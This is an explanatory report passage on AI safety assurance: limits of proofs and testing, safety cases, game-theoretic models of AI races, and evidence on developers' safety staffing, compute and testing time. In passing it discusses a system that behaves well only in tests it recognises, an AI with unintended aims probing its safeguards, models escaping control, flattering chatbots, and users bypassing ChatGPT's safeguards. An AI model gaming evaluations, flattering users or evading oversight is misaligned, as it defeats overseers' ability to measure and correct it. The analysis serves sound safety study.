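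Dalrymple and colleagues give two replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model. The first is that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, an accurate enough model must be possible. But that model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, in a form people can't read or have no reason to trust. Their second reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is a good reason to write the model down, but the assumptions could still be wrong.

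Even software backed by a flawless proof can fail because of the machine it runs on. Attacks on the physical properties of hardware have broken some formally verified systems, whose proofs rested on assumptions about those properties.

A developer who wants a chatbot never to give harmful advice would struggle to write a formula for harm, because whether advice harms someone depends on many facts about that person, and people disagree about borderline cases. The developer could instead use something easier to measure, such as whether users complain. But an AI that tries hard to avoid complaints may learn to give advice whose harm people notice only years later. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. A rough formula may therefore work well with a weak system but fail with a strong one, which is better at finding ways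 to satisfy the formula without doing what people meant.

Narrower rules are easier to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest starting with computers that nobody can log into without the right password, or DNA synthesisers that can't make certain pathogens. A synthesiser could check every order against a list of known pathogens, but a superintelligence might design one that isn't on the list. A specification that excluded every molecule dangerous to people would have to draw on biology as well as computer science.

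People have built parts of this system for narrow uses. seL4, the core of an operating system, has a formal proof of its properties, which took its developers an enormous amount of work. Engineers have written world models by hand for aircraft controllers, and robots can have proven limits on their chance of a collision. AI has also become better at proving theorems. Tegmark and Omohundro report that it could prove 56.5% of a standard collection in 2020 and 82.6% in 2022. This progress mostly helps the verifier, which still depends on a sound world model and specification. The *International AI Safety Report* found no comparable assurance for general-purpose AI in 2026.

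Pérez-Acle suggests a way to make the verifier's job easier. A gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that contains everything it must allow and nothing it must refuse, so it doesn't have to sort every program correctly into safe and unsafe. It can decide the remaining cases either way, and the more of these there are, the simpler its rule can be. A bank's gatekeeper, for instance, might have to allow the usual electricity payment and refuse any payee the owner has never approved, but be free to delay a large gift to a new charity.

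### What a million clean tests can show

Without a proof, developers have to rely largely on tests. The forged-invoice example at the start used the rule that n tests without a failure leave room for a failure rate p of up to about 3/n. That limit is the p at which the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, (1 − p)^n is very close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, or p ≈ 3/n. At 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 3/n.

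This result is strong only for a product with few users. The table assumes a billion uses a day.

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate is below about | Failures a day could still reach |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 3 |

Even a million tests without a failure can't rule out 3,000 failures a day. To rule out more than one a day, the developer would need 3 billion tests without a failure. The actual rate may be far lower, but the tests alone can't show that.

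The failure rate that testing can support also depends on the level of confidence required. Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without help from its test driver, and say its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That claim holds at about 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, the same test supports only a rate below three per million miles.

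Testing alone can't practically show that a superintelligence has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe, because a developer would need about 30,000 years of realistic operation without one. Running many copies at once would shorten the test, but each copy would need enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, and a single failure might leave no one able to continue.

The rule also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers, who may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they get used to them. A million safe miles from the early days would then be weaker evidence that later miles will be safe. Attackers widen the gap between tests and real use because they look for the rare inputs that testers missed. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its safeguards within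 a day.

Suppose a system always behaves well in tests it recognises. Then only the tests it doesn't recognise are evidence of how it behaves in real use. If it recognises half of them, only 500,000 of a million clean tests count, and the limit on its failure rate doubles to 6 in a million. If it recognises 99%, only 10,000 count, and 300,000 failures a day remain possible. If it recognises all of them, even a billion clean tests set no limit on how often it fails in real use.

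Knowing how a system works can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a bad payment gets through only if two separate filters both miss it, and each misses fewer than 1 in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, both miss fewer than 1 in a million. A developer could show this with about 3,000 error-free tests of each filter, instead of 3 million of the whole system. But the smaller number is enough only if the mistakes are independent, and a forgery good enough to get past one filter is more likely than usual to get past the other, especially if its maker was trying to beat both.

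### How other industries accept risk

Engineers in other fields don't promise perfect safety either. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade. A better theory of how bridges carry loads helped engineers reduce the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Some bridges still fall, but people accept the risk because it is small and they need to cross rivers, and they accept the risk of flying for similar reasons.

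Regulators can set stricter limits for worse accidents with a societal risk curve, which shows how often accidents of each size are allowed to happen. A society might allow an accident that kills one person to happen once a year, but one that kills a thousand people to happen only once in 100,000 years. At these rates, the larger accident would cause an average of one death a century, and the smaller one a hundred. The limit is stricter for the larger accident because people are less willing to accept many deaths at once. An accident that could kill everyone would be at the far end of the curve, where the permitted frequency is lowest.

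A safety case is a developer's argument that its system stays within such a limit. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for frontier AI developers, who should be able to explain, before developing or releasing a system, why it poses no unacceptable risk.

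For the bill-paying assistant, the main claim might be that wrong payments cost a household less than $1 a year on average. If a wrong payment typically loses $500, the developer has to show that fewer than one household in 500 has one each year. A trial in which 1,500 households used the assistant for a year without a wrong payment would be just enough, since 3/1,500 is 1 in 500. The safety case would also include the proof that the payment filter blocks unapproved payees, and would state the assumption that fraudsters don't improve after the trial. A reviewer can challenge the trial, the proof and the assumption separately. If fraudsters do improve, the developer knows which part of the argument has failed.

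In September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier reinforcement-learning runs continue. This would move the decision to well before release, which makes sense because a model can do damage during training or testing, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. But it would also make the safety case harder to write, because reinforcement learning changes the model and the argument has to cover versions that don't exist yet. This is a practical form of Gumbau Mezquita's problem with systems that rewrite themselves. A developer could reduce it by limiting how much training happens at a time and testing the model again before each new stage.

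The comparison with bridges is also imperfect, because engineers learned a great deal from counting collapses and studying the wreckage. No such record exists for superintelligence, and people may not survive the failures needed to compile one. An early safety case for such a system would therefore have to rely on experience with weaker systems and on an argument that this experience still applies.

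### Is careful practice enough?

Amodei's claim that the right choices can make AI's risks very small depends on such an argument. He thinks whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore disagrees with people who see AI development as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He believes people can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

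In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz agrees that careless developers can make the risks much worse, and that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. But he disputes that excellent operations and a moderate amount of caution would be enough for superintelligence. He thinks even the standard Anthropic wants others to match is far too low, and that Amodei has to believe otherwise for Anthropic's strategy to make sense. Having a motive to believe it doesn't make Amodei wrong, but somebody still has to show why careful practice would be enough for a superintelligence.

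Hunt thinks a safety solution must be perfect, because a superintelligence would find and exploit any gap. He put this to Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, who replied that "there is no 'perfect' in the real world", only good enough and not good enough. Leike added that the required standard depends on how the technology develops. Yampolskiy agrees with Hunt that any solution will be probabilistic, but thinks safety research may still be better than nothing. According to Scientific American, he thinks it might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to 2%.

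Hunt's objection is strong if the AI is trying to get around its safeguards. A bridge fails when a load happens to fall on its weak point, so engineers can estimate how often that will happen. An AI with unintended aims could search for weak points in its safeguards, and it might start with a gap that ordinary use would reach only once in a billion times. Small gaps matter much less if the AI has no such aims, because it isn't looking for them.

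The remaining risk therefore depends heavily on how sure people are of the AI's aims. Suppose a developer has reduced the chance of an accidental catastrophe to one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the AI has dangerous aims and can get past every safeguard. The total risk is then about 1%, and making accidents ten times rarer would hardly change it. To lower it much, the developer would need either much better evidence about the AI's aims or safeguards that work even if those aims are bad.

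## When does competition lead developers to spend less on safety?

Safeguards take time to build and test, and a developer that takes the time may fall behind a rival that doesn't. Whether a developer takes the time anyway depends on how close its rival is, how much it would lose by coming second, and who would suffer if the system failed. Most research on these pressures is mathematical, because nobody has finished a race to superintelligence and researchers can't run one as an experiment.

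### How a small lead limits safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to develop the first powerful AI, and many later models build on it. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

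A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. When the leader chooses safety s, the follower can accept second place or try to win by taking fewer precautions. Second place is worth s(1 − e) to the follower, because the leader's AI is safe with probability s. To win, the follower must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and winning that way is worth about s − Δ. The follower therefore accepts second place only if

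s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. If the leader chooses more safety than Δ/e, the follower overtakes it.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the highest safety the leader can choose without being undercut is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower would get 0.3 from coming second and almost 0.4 from undercutting. The follower would undercut, the leader would cut its own safety to get back in front, and this would continue until the leader reached 0.4. With enmity of only 0.2, the leader can choose complete safety. Armstrong and colleagues give the same limit, the lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e).

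The more capable team wins in both examples, so the disaster comes from the leader rather than a reckless outsider. The follower can contribute to it without building anything dangerous, simply by being close enough that the leader could lose the race by being careful.

### More teams, smaller leads

Adding teams usually makes the race closer. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and μ, the best of n teams leads the second best by an average of μ/(n + 1). When μ is 0.6 and enmity is 1, the average lead with two teams is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With five teams, the average lead falls to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%.

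The parameter μ measures how much ability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is large, a team that drops its precautions gains little advantage, and the race is safer. If μ is close to zero, the teams are nearly equal and take no precautions. Armstrong and colleagues think people can do little about μ, since it depends on the technology, but can reduce enmity by building trust and sharing discoveries, and can also encourage teams to merge.

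Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that more competitors make a race more dangerous. In their model, firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at or above human level. Each firm divides limited resources, such as computing power and staff, between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources stay the same but more firms share them, the firms put more into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a disaster.

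The effect of government limits on developers' computing power would depend on the number of firms. In the model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. If there are few firms, they also spend some of the extra resources on safety, and AGI becomes less likely to cause a disaster, but with many firms a disaster becomes more likely. According to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the economists work, Dziuda favours having fewer competitors and giving them enough support to pursue both safety and new capabilities. In the model, a cautious, publicly funded AGI project could also make private firms more careful.

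### Racing for a prize that isn't worth winning

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that with enough competitors, firms keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. For example, suppose the first firm to build AGI gains $100 billion if the system is safe, and every firm loses $1,000 billion if there is a disaster. Suppose also that a rival will build AGI anyway, with a 20% chance of disaster.

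A firm that stays out expects to lose 0.2 × $1,000 billion = $200 billion. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, it expects the same loss from disaster but also a gain of 0.8 × 0.5 × $100 billion = $40 billion from the prize. Its net expected loss is $160 billion, so it joins. Both firms would be better off if nobody built AGI.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region" and argues that a worse disaster would not deter anyone. If the disaster costs $10,000 billion instead, staying out loses $2,000 billion and joining loses $1,960 billion. Joining is still $40 billion better because the cost of the disaster is the same either way. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters would not stop the race, because the prize for winning would remain. If he is right, the early failures that Rohin Shah expected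 people to learn from might teach developers a lot without slowing them down.

The cost of a disaster cancels out only if the firm's decision doesn't affect the risk. Suppose that joining makes its rival hurry, which raises the chance of disaster from 20% to 21%. If a disaster would cost the firm $1,000 billion, the extra percentage point adds $10 billion to its expected loss, and joining still pays. If a disaster would cost it $10,000 billion, the added loss is $100 billion, which is more than the prize is worth, so the firm stays out. A small firm far behind the leaders might reasonably think it makes no difference to the risk. The leading developers can't easily claim this, because their rivals watch what they do.

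A firm can also influence its rivals in favour of safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if one firm convincingly commits to spending more on safety and moving more slowly, its rivals should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. But rivals have little reason to believe a commitment that the firm can quietly drop. The same problem may explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions to compete. A rule that binds every firm lets each one be careful without falling behind.

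### Could rivals choose to slow down?

In September 2026, Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to.

The model has two firms, and each can change its speed of development at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Safety research advances at a steady speed g, which is below 1. There is no risk of disaster as long as both firms' capabilities stay within the limit of what safety research can handle. If either firm exceeds that limit, a disaster can strike at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm "paces" if it advances at speed g and stays within the limit.

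The main result is easiest to derive if the risk is a constant rate λ whenever a firm is over the limit. A firm developing at full speed adds α to its own profit growth rate and subtracts β from its rival's. Profits therefore grow at α − β if both firms race and at g(α − β) if both pace. Both firms race if the difference, (1 − g)(α − β), is greater than λ.

Now suppose the rival is certain to race. A firm slightly ahead could stay at the safe limit until the rival caught up. It would avoid the risk λ for a while, but give up growth of (1 − g)α from its own development. The rival's progress would hurt the firm either way, so the firm would slow down on its own only if λ were greater than (1 − g)α.

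For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 0.3 a year, and safety research advances at half of racing speed, the two cutoffs for the rate of disaster are 0.10 and 0.25 a year, or yearly chances of nearly 10% and about 22%. Below the first cutoff, the firms race. Above the second, pacing is stable but permanent racing is not. Between the two, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects the other to do. Both would prefer to pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing only loses its lead. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the race continues because the leader would be about 1.5% worse off if it slowed down alone.

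Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because the firms give up less growth by staying within the limit. If safety research advanced at 80% of racing speed, the cutoffs in this example would fall to 0.04 and 0.10.

These firms tolerate far more risk than the public would, because they count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that also cared about the harm to society would pace more readily. But their model makes pacing look easier than it is, because it assumes everyone knows exactly how much capability safety research can handle. Real developers could race past the limit without realising it. If they are already far beyond it when they find out, the model implies that waiting for safety research to catch up may cost more than they are willing to lose.

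### How much should rivals know about each other?

Agreements to slow down are easier to keep if each side can see what the other is doing. But Armstrong and colleagues found that information can also make a race more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster their formulas give when μ is 1 and enmity is 0.5.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
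|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Risk is lowest when teams don't know their own capabilities, because they can't tell whether cutting corners on safety will help them win. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a good reason to cut corners. If teams already know their own capabilities, also knowing one another's can lower or raise the risk. It lowers the risk in the cases shown in the table, but with μ at 4 and enmity at 1, it raises the risk for two teams from 8% to 23%.

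More teams usually mean more danger, but adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five if each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied a similar race between countries developing a dangerous military technology. Countries that learn one another's capabilities may compete less if they find they are far apart, or drastically cut safety if they find they are close. Overall, Emery-Xu and colleagues found less risk when every country knew all the capabilities than when each knew only its own.

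Fudenberg and Koh give a stronger argument for openness. In one version of their model, a firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys the system. A firm that can hide its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival finds out, so it has more reason to cheat on an agreement to pace. Their formula can be applied to firms that discount future profits by 30% a year, with the same α and β as before and safety research again at half speed. At a disaster rate of 0.15 a year, these firms can keep pacing only if they can hide their progress for less than about 22 months. At 0.12, the limit is about 8 months. Firms need more openness to keep pacing when the technology is less dangerous, because they have less reason to hold back.

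Openness may not be enough if rivals don't trust each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to stop development permanently, without being sure the other is rational enough to stop. If trust is low, they race until disaster strikes. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quotes a further result in his newsletter, *Import AI 468*. When firms learn about each other's actions sooner, it is less risky for each to wait for the other to stop first. With moderate trust, a little more transparency can therefore make firms less willing to stop, although much more transparency makes them willing again.

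These models reach different conclusions about information partly because Armstrong's teams choose their level of safety once, while Fudenberg and Koh's firms keep watching and responding to each other. Today's developers release new AI models every few months, which gives them many chances to respond. The final stage of a race to superintelligence could be more like Armstrong's model, especially if AI sped up research so much that one developer could win before its rivals noticed.

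### How people behave in a race

The models assume that firms calculate their best move, but people often don't. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a simplified race in pairs. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5 steps. The game lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

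*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a later study that used the same game with language models as players, lists the payoffs for each round:

| Your choice | Other player chooses Safe | Other player chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2.0 |

Choosing Unsafe earned a player 1.4 more than choosing Safe, whatever the other player did, but it also raised the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. For a player who always chose it, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. In the 60% group, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% risk.

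Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how safely people played when the maximum risk was 90% and when it was 60%, though before the experiment they had predicted safer play at 90%. Many people chose Unsafe even at 90%. A person's general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either, though the researchers had expected it to.

In the 2,888 choices that players made after the first round, the clearest other pattern was that players responded to their opponent. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

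The evidence that falling behind makes players more likely to choose Unsafe is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. If position had no effect, a result at least this strong would appear by chance about 5% of the time (p = 0.048). When the researchers excluded first-round choices, the effect was a little smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.113). Players who had just chosen Unsafe were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose it again when they were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so the patterns need to be tested in a new experiment.

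Unlike in an AI race, a setback in the game affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment doesn't show how people behave when their risk could harm everyone. Every player also had a rival, so we can't tell how much of the Unsafe behaviour came from competition and how much from the higher pay. Still, the way players responded to their opponents fits the idea of a race to the bottom. The reverse could also happen, since people were more likely to play safely after their opponent had.

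### When competition rewards safety

All these models assume that a developer has to give up speed to be safer. The developer may give up little or nothing if customers prefer safer products, or if a safety method also improves the product.

Suppose that in Armstrong's model each unit of safety lowers a team's score by only half as much as before. To overtake a leader who is ahead by Δ, the follower must now cut its safety twice as far, so the leader can maintain safety of up to 2Δ/e, where e is enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's maximum safety rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 20%. If safety doesn't lower the score at all, the leader can be completely safe. If safety raises the score, meaning the safety tax is negative, even a careless developer has a reason to invest in it.

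A developer that causes an accident may also lose customers, staff and investors. If an AI assistant that pays bills emptied a thousand bank accounts, its maker would probably lose more than it had saved by skipping tests. The threat of such losses gives even a developer that cares only about money a reason to spend on safety, provided people can trace the accident back to it.

Amodei's race to the top relies on the same market forces. He hopes to make responsible practices so attractive that competitors copy them. His main example is job applicants, but he says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Published safety methods can also spread directly, because any developer can use them. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission.

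Amodei also accepts that the race to the bottom is "very real" and that his own strategy has a drawback. A leading company has more influence on the others, but by staying in the lead it also speeds up the whole field. In Armstrong's model, a company with a large lead can be safe without losing it, but if it keeps moving to protect that lead, it gives its rivals a reason to hurry. Amodei believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, but this is hard to check because nobody can observe how fast the field would have moved without Anthropic.

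Outsiders also can't reward safety work they can't see. A developer gains little by spending an extra month looking for a fault nobody else knows about, because if the search finds nothing, the product looks the same as before.

### Volkswagen, Boeing and hidden harm

The website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues, in *Won't the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent?*, that customers don't reliably punish careless companies enough to make them fall behind. It cites Volkswagen, which cheated on emissions tests from 2008 to 2015, and Boeing, whose 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Both companies remain giants in highly competitive industries.

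The two cases show different ways customers can fail to make a company act safely. Volkswagen programmed its cars to detect emissions tests and reduce their emissions only during them. The cars drove well for their owners, while the extra pollution harmed everyone who breathed the air. Even an owner who knew about the cheating would have had little selfish reason to buy a different car.

Boeing's customers had good reason to care about safety, since neither airlines nor passengers want crashes. But according to the book's website, Boeing's managers knew about flaws in the flight control system and downplayed them. The airlines could not punish Boeing for flaws they didn't know about, and people had died by the time the airlines found out.

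Opponents of AI development picked these two examples to support their argument, so the examples don't show how often companies benefit from cutting corners. Both companies also suffered heavy losses once the truth came out, and they might have done better by being honest.

Whether competition encourages an AI developer to prevent a particular harm depends on who suffers it and whether the buyer can see it coming.

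| Failure | Who suffers | What the buyer notices |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant pays a forged invoice | The household using it | The missing money, usually within weeks |
| A chatbot flatters its users and confirms their mistakes | The users | Often nothing, and many enjoy it |
| A chatbot helps a fraudster write fake invoices | The fraudster's victims | A useful product |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | Potentially everyone | Nothing until the attack |
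| A model escapes its developer's control | Potentially everyone | Nothing until it happens, and perhaps not even then |

Competition deals best with failures like the forged invoice. It may encourage developers to make chatbots more flattering, because a developer whose chatbot corrects its users could lose them to a rival. A customer who uses a model for fraud has little reason to demand a safer one, because the harm falls on other people, as it did when Volkswagen's cars exceeded emissions limits. Unlike the Volkswagen owner, the fraudster also wants the harm. If a model escapes its developer's control, the buyer can't see the fault beforehand, and most of the people harmed never bought anything.

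Economists can also overlook the harm that accidents do to consumers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models how AI companies and their business customers invest in safety, measures welfare as the benefit to consumers plus industry profits and does not directly count this harm.

### What makes the pressure strong or weak

The pressure to cut safety comes largely from the prize for being first and from the fact that a developer bears only part of the harm it risks. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) tries to separate these two effects by comparing a race with full coordination between the firms. If the firms stop competing for the prize but still ignore the harm they might do to one another, the chance of catastrophe falls to 12%, which removes about 91% of the extra risk that racing creates. If they keep competing but each takes into account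 the harm to all of them, the chance is 33%, and then ending the competition removes only about 39% of the original extra risk.

The contest's share changes so much because the two causes multiply each other. A firm that counts a fifth of the harm needs a prize only a fifth as large to justify the same risk. A policy that reduces either cause therefore also weakens the effect of the other. The percentages depend on an assumed amount of racing at the start, so they don't measure how dangerous the real race is.

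A developer gains less from being first if it can come second and still do well. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that firms deploy too early when being first brings a large advantage, and that this is more likely when their technologies are similar. Without such an advantage, competition can instead delay deployment, because each firm may wait for its rivals to try the technology first and learn from their mistakes. A bank might well wait to launch a bill-paying assistant, for example, since it could still win customers a year later.

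A developer that expects the first superintelligence to dominate the world economy would not want to wait, and countries may feel even more pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In Armstrong's model, a government that believes this has enmity close to 1, so its leading developer can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows. Rendall and colleagues warn that such a race could lower safety standards, but they also write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States could provoke China into the race it fears by acting as though that race had already begun.

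Even countries that distrust each other may have selfish reasons not to race to superintelligence. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay about a 2026 game-theory paper, argues that racing is not always a country's best choice. If a government expects to lose control of the system it builds, winning is worth little to it. Understanding AI therefore matters to the decision to race, because a government or company that doesn't recognize this danger will overestimate the value of winning.

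For most current products, competition probably does more good than harm when the customer suffers from a failure, notices it and can switch to a better supplier. The pressure to cut safety is strongest when rivals are closely matched, they expect the winner to take nearly everything, precautions cause real delay and most of the harm would fall on other people. It is weaker when the leader is well ahead, when coming second is still worthwhile, or when rivals can see each other slow down and expect each other to keep doing so. A race to superintelligence could easily meet all the conditions for strong pressure, even if the same companies compete to make their everyday products safer.

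## How much do developers invest in safety?

Models of racing predict that closely matched developers will invest too little in safety, but they don't measure how much real developers invest. Companies publish few figures on this, so outsiders have tried to estimate it by counting staff, publications and days of testing. Each of these counts could be far off.

### Staff and publications

The Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) estimated in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that four leading AI companies had about 373 people working full-time on safety, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. OpenAI had about 200 of the safety staff, and xAI reportedly had two or three.

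The percentage depends heavily on who else a company employs. Hiring more salespeople lowers it even if every safety researcher stays. The research organisation Epoch AI found that within about a year, sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open positions and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. If 40% of the staff at Olson's four companies do technical work, the 373 safety staff make up about 8.5% of the technical staff.

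The answer also depends on which jobs count as safety work. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the whole field, including universities and nonprofits, at 604 full-time technical staff. Olson's total for four companies is more than 60% of that number, but the two counts probably use different definitions. Olson counted "safety-oriented roles", which may include policy staff and people who build filters against misuse.

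Developers could answer this question themselves. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard of AI companies, the Future of Life Institute surveyed companies on how many of their technical staff work mainly on safety. Five companies returned the survey, but only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number ("10+"). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams without giving their size.

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* estimates safety's share of research by counting publications. Finke had an AI model sort 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers by their titles. Safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic. But a reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's alignment posts appear only on a separate website, which Finke had left out.

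Another reader objected that frontier developers rarely publish the research that makes their models more capable. Suppose a company runs 100 projects, 20 of them on safety, and publishes those 20 but only five of the others. Safety then makes up 80% of its publications but only 20% of its research. Google DeepMind's count is biased toward understating safety's share, because the company also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its language models. Finke calls the link between his count and real effort dubious.

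### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A company's use of computing power can show its priorities sooner than its staff numbers can, since chips are easier to reassign than people. In one week in July 2026, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for research and development went to safety. Outsiders generally know little about how companies use computing power. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the average score on an index of AI companies' transparency fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025, and computing resources were among the major gaps.

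In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by then on aligning superintelligence over the next four years. It gave the work to a new Superalignment team led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and hoped to solve the main technical problems within those four years.

The words "to date" limited OpenAI's pledge to 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, however much it bought later. If it had secured 100 units by then and bought another 400 over the four years, it would owe safety work 20 of the 500 units, or 4%.

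The team apparently did not receive even that much. Fortune reported in May 2024, based on about half a dozen unnamed sources, that the team never came close to getting 20% and that OpenAI repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. The sources also said OpenAI had never made clear how to calculate the share. Leike publicly supported part of this account, writing that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

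The Superalignment team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike went to Anthropic and criticised OpenAI for focusing on "shiny products" over safety (Fortune, 2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI has since told the Future of Life Institute that it has several safety research teams. One of their projects, Automating Alignment, sounds close to the Superalignment team's original plan.

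OpenAI also pointed the institute to a $25 billion commitment by its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation will divide this between health and "AI resilience", which includes independent testing, industry standards and safety research. The foundation has promised to invest at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026, but OpenAI gave no breakdown between the two. This money is in addition to what the company spends to make its own models safe, so it doesn't show how large that spending is.

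### From six months of testing to a few weeks

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI gave testers six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but gave some testers of its later model o3 less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. According to the Washington Post, OpenAI had already limited safety tests of GPT-4o to one week in 2024, and planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

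OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners on GPT-4o, though it recognised the launch had been stressful for its teams. In 2025 it said automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation helps with tests that have a clear score, but it helps less in finding dangers nobody has thought of. If the account of GPT-4 is right, testers using the methods of the time could not have found some of that model's dangerous capabilities in a week.

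In its 2026 survey, the institute asked companies for the longest continuous access any outside tester had before their latest release. Two companies chose "more than two weeks" when they could also have chosen more than three or more than five. This is longer than the shortest periods reported for o3, but it isn't fair to compare one company's longest test with another's shortest.

Outside testers of recent models also get better access than ordinary users. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI let some of them use a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and showed the chain of thought to those who needed it. A tester with this access may learn more in two weeks than one with an ordinary account would in a month. But OpenAI told the institute that METR had chosen not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, partly because METR lacked the capacity, which more time before release would not have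 fixed.

OpenAI also said that outside testers finished only after its own staff were using the model widely. A test completed just before public release comes too late to prevent harm during internal use. In the meantime, OpenAI relies mainly on a monitoring system in which another AI reads the chains of thought and actions of its internal coding agents and flags anything that looks wrong.

### Late and missing safety reports

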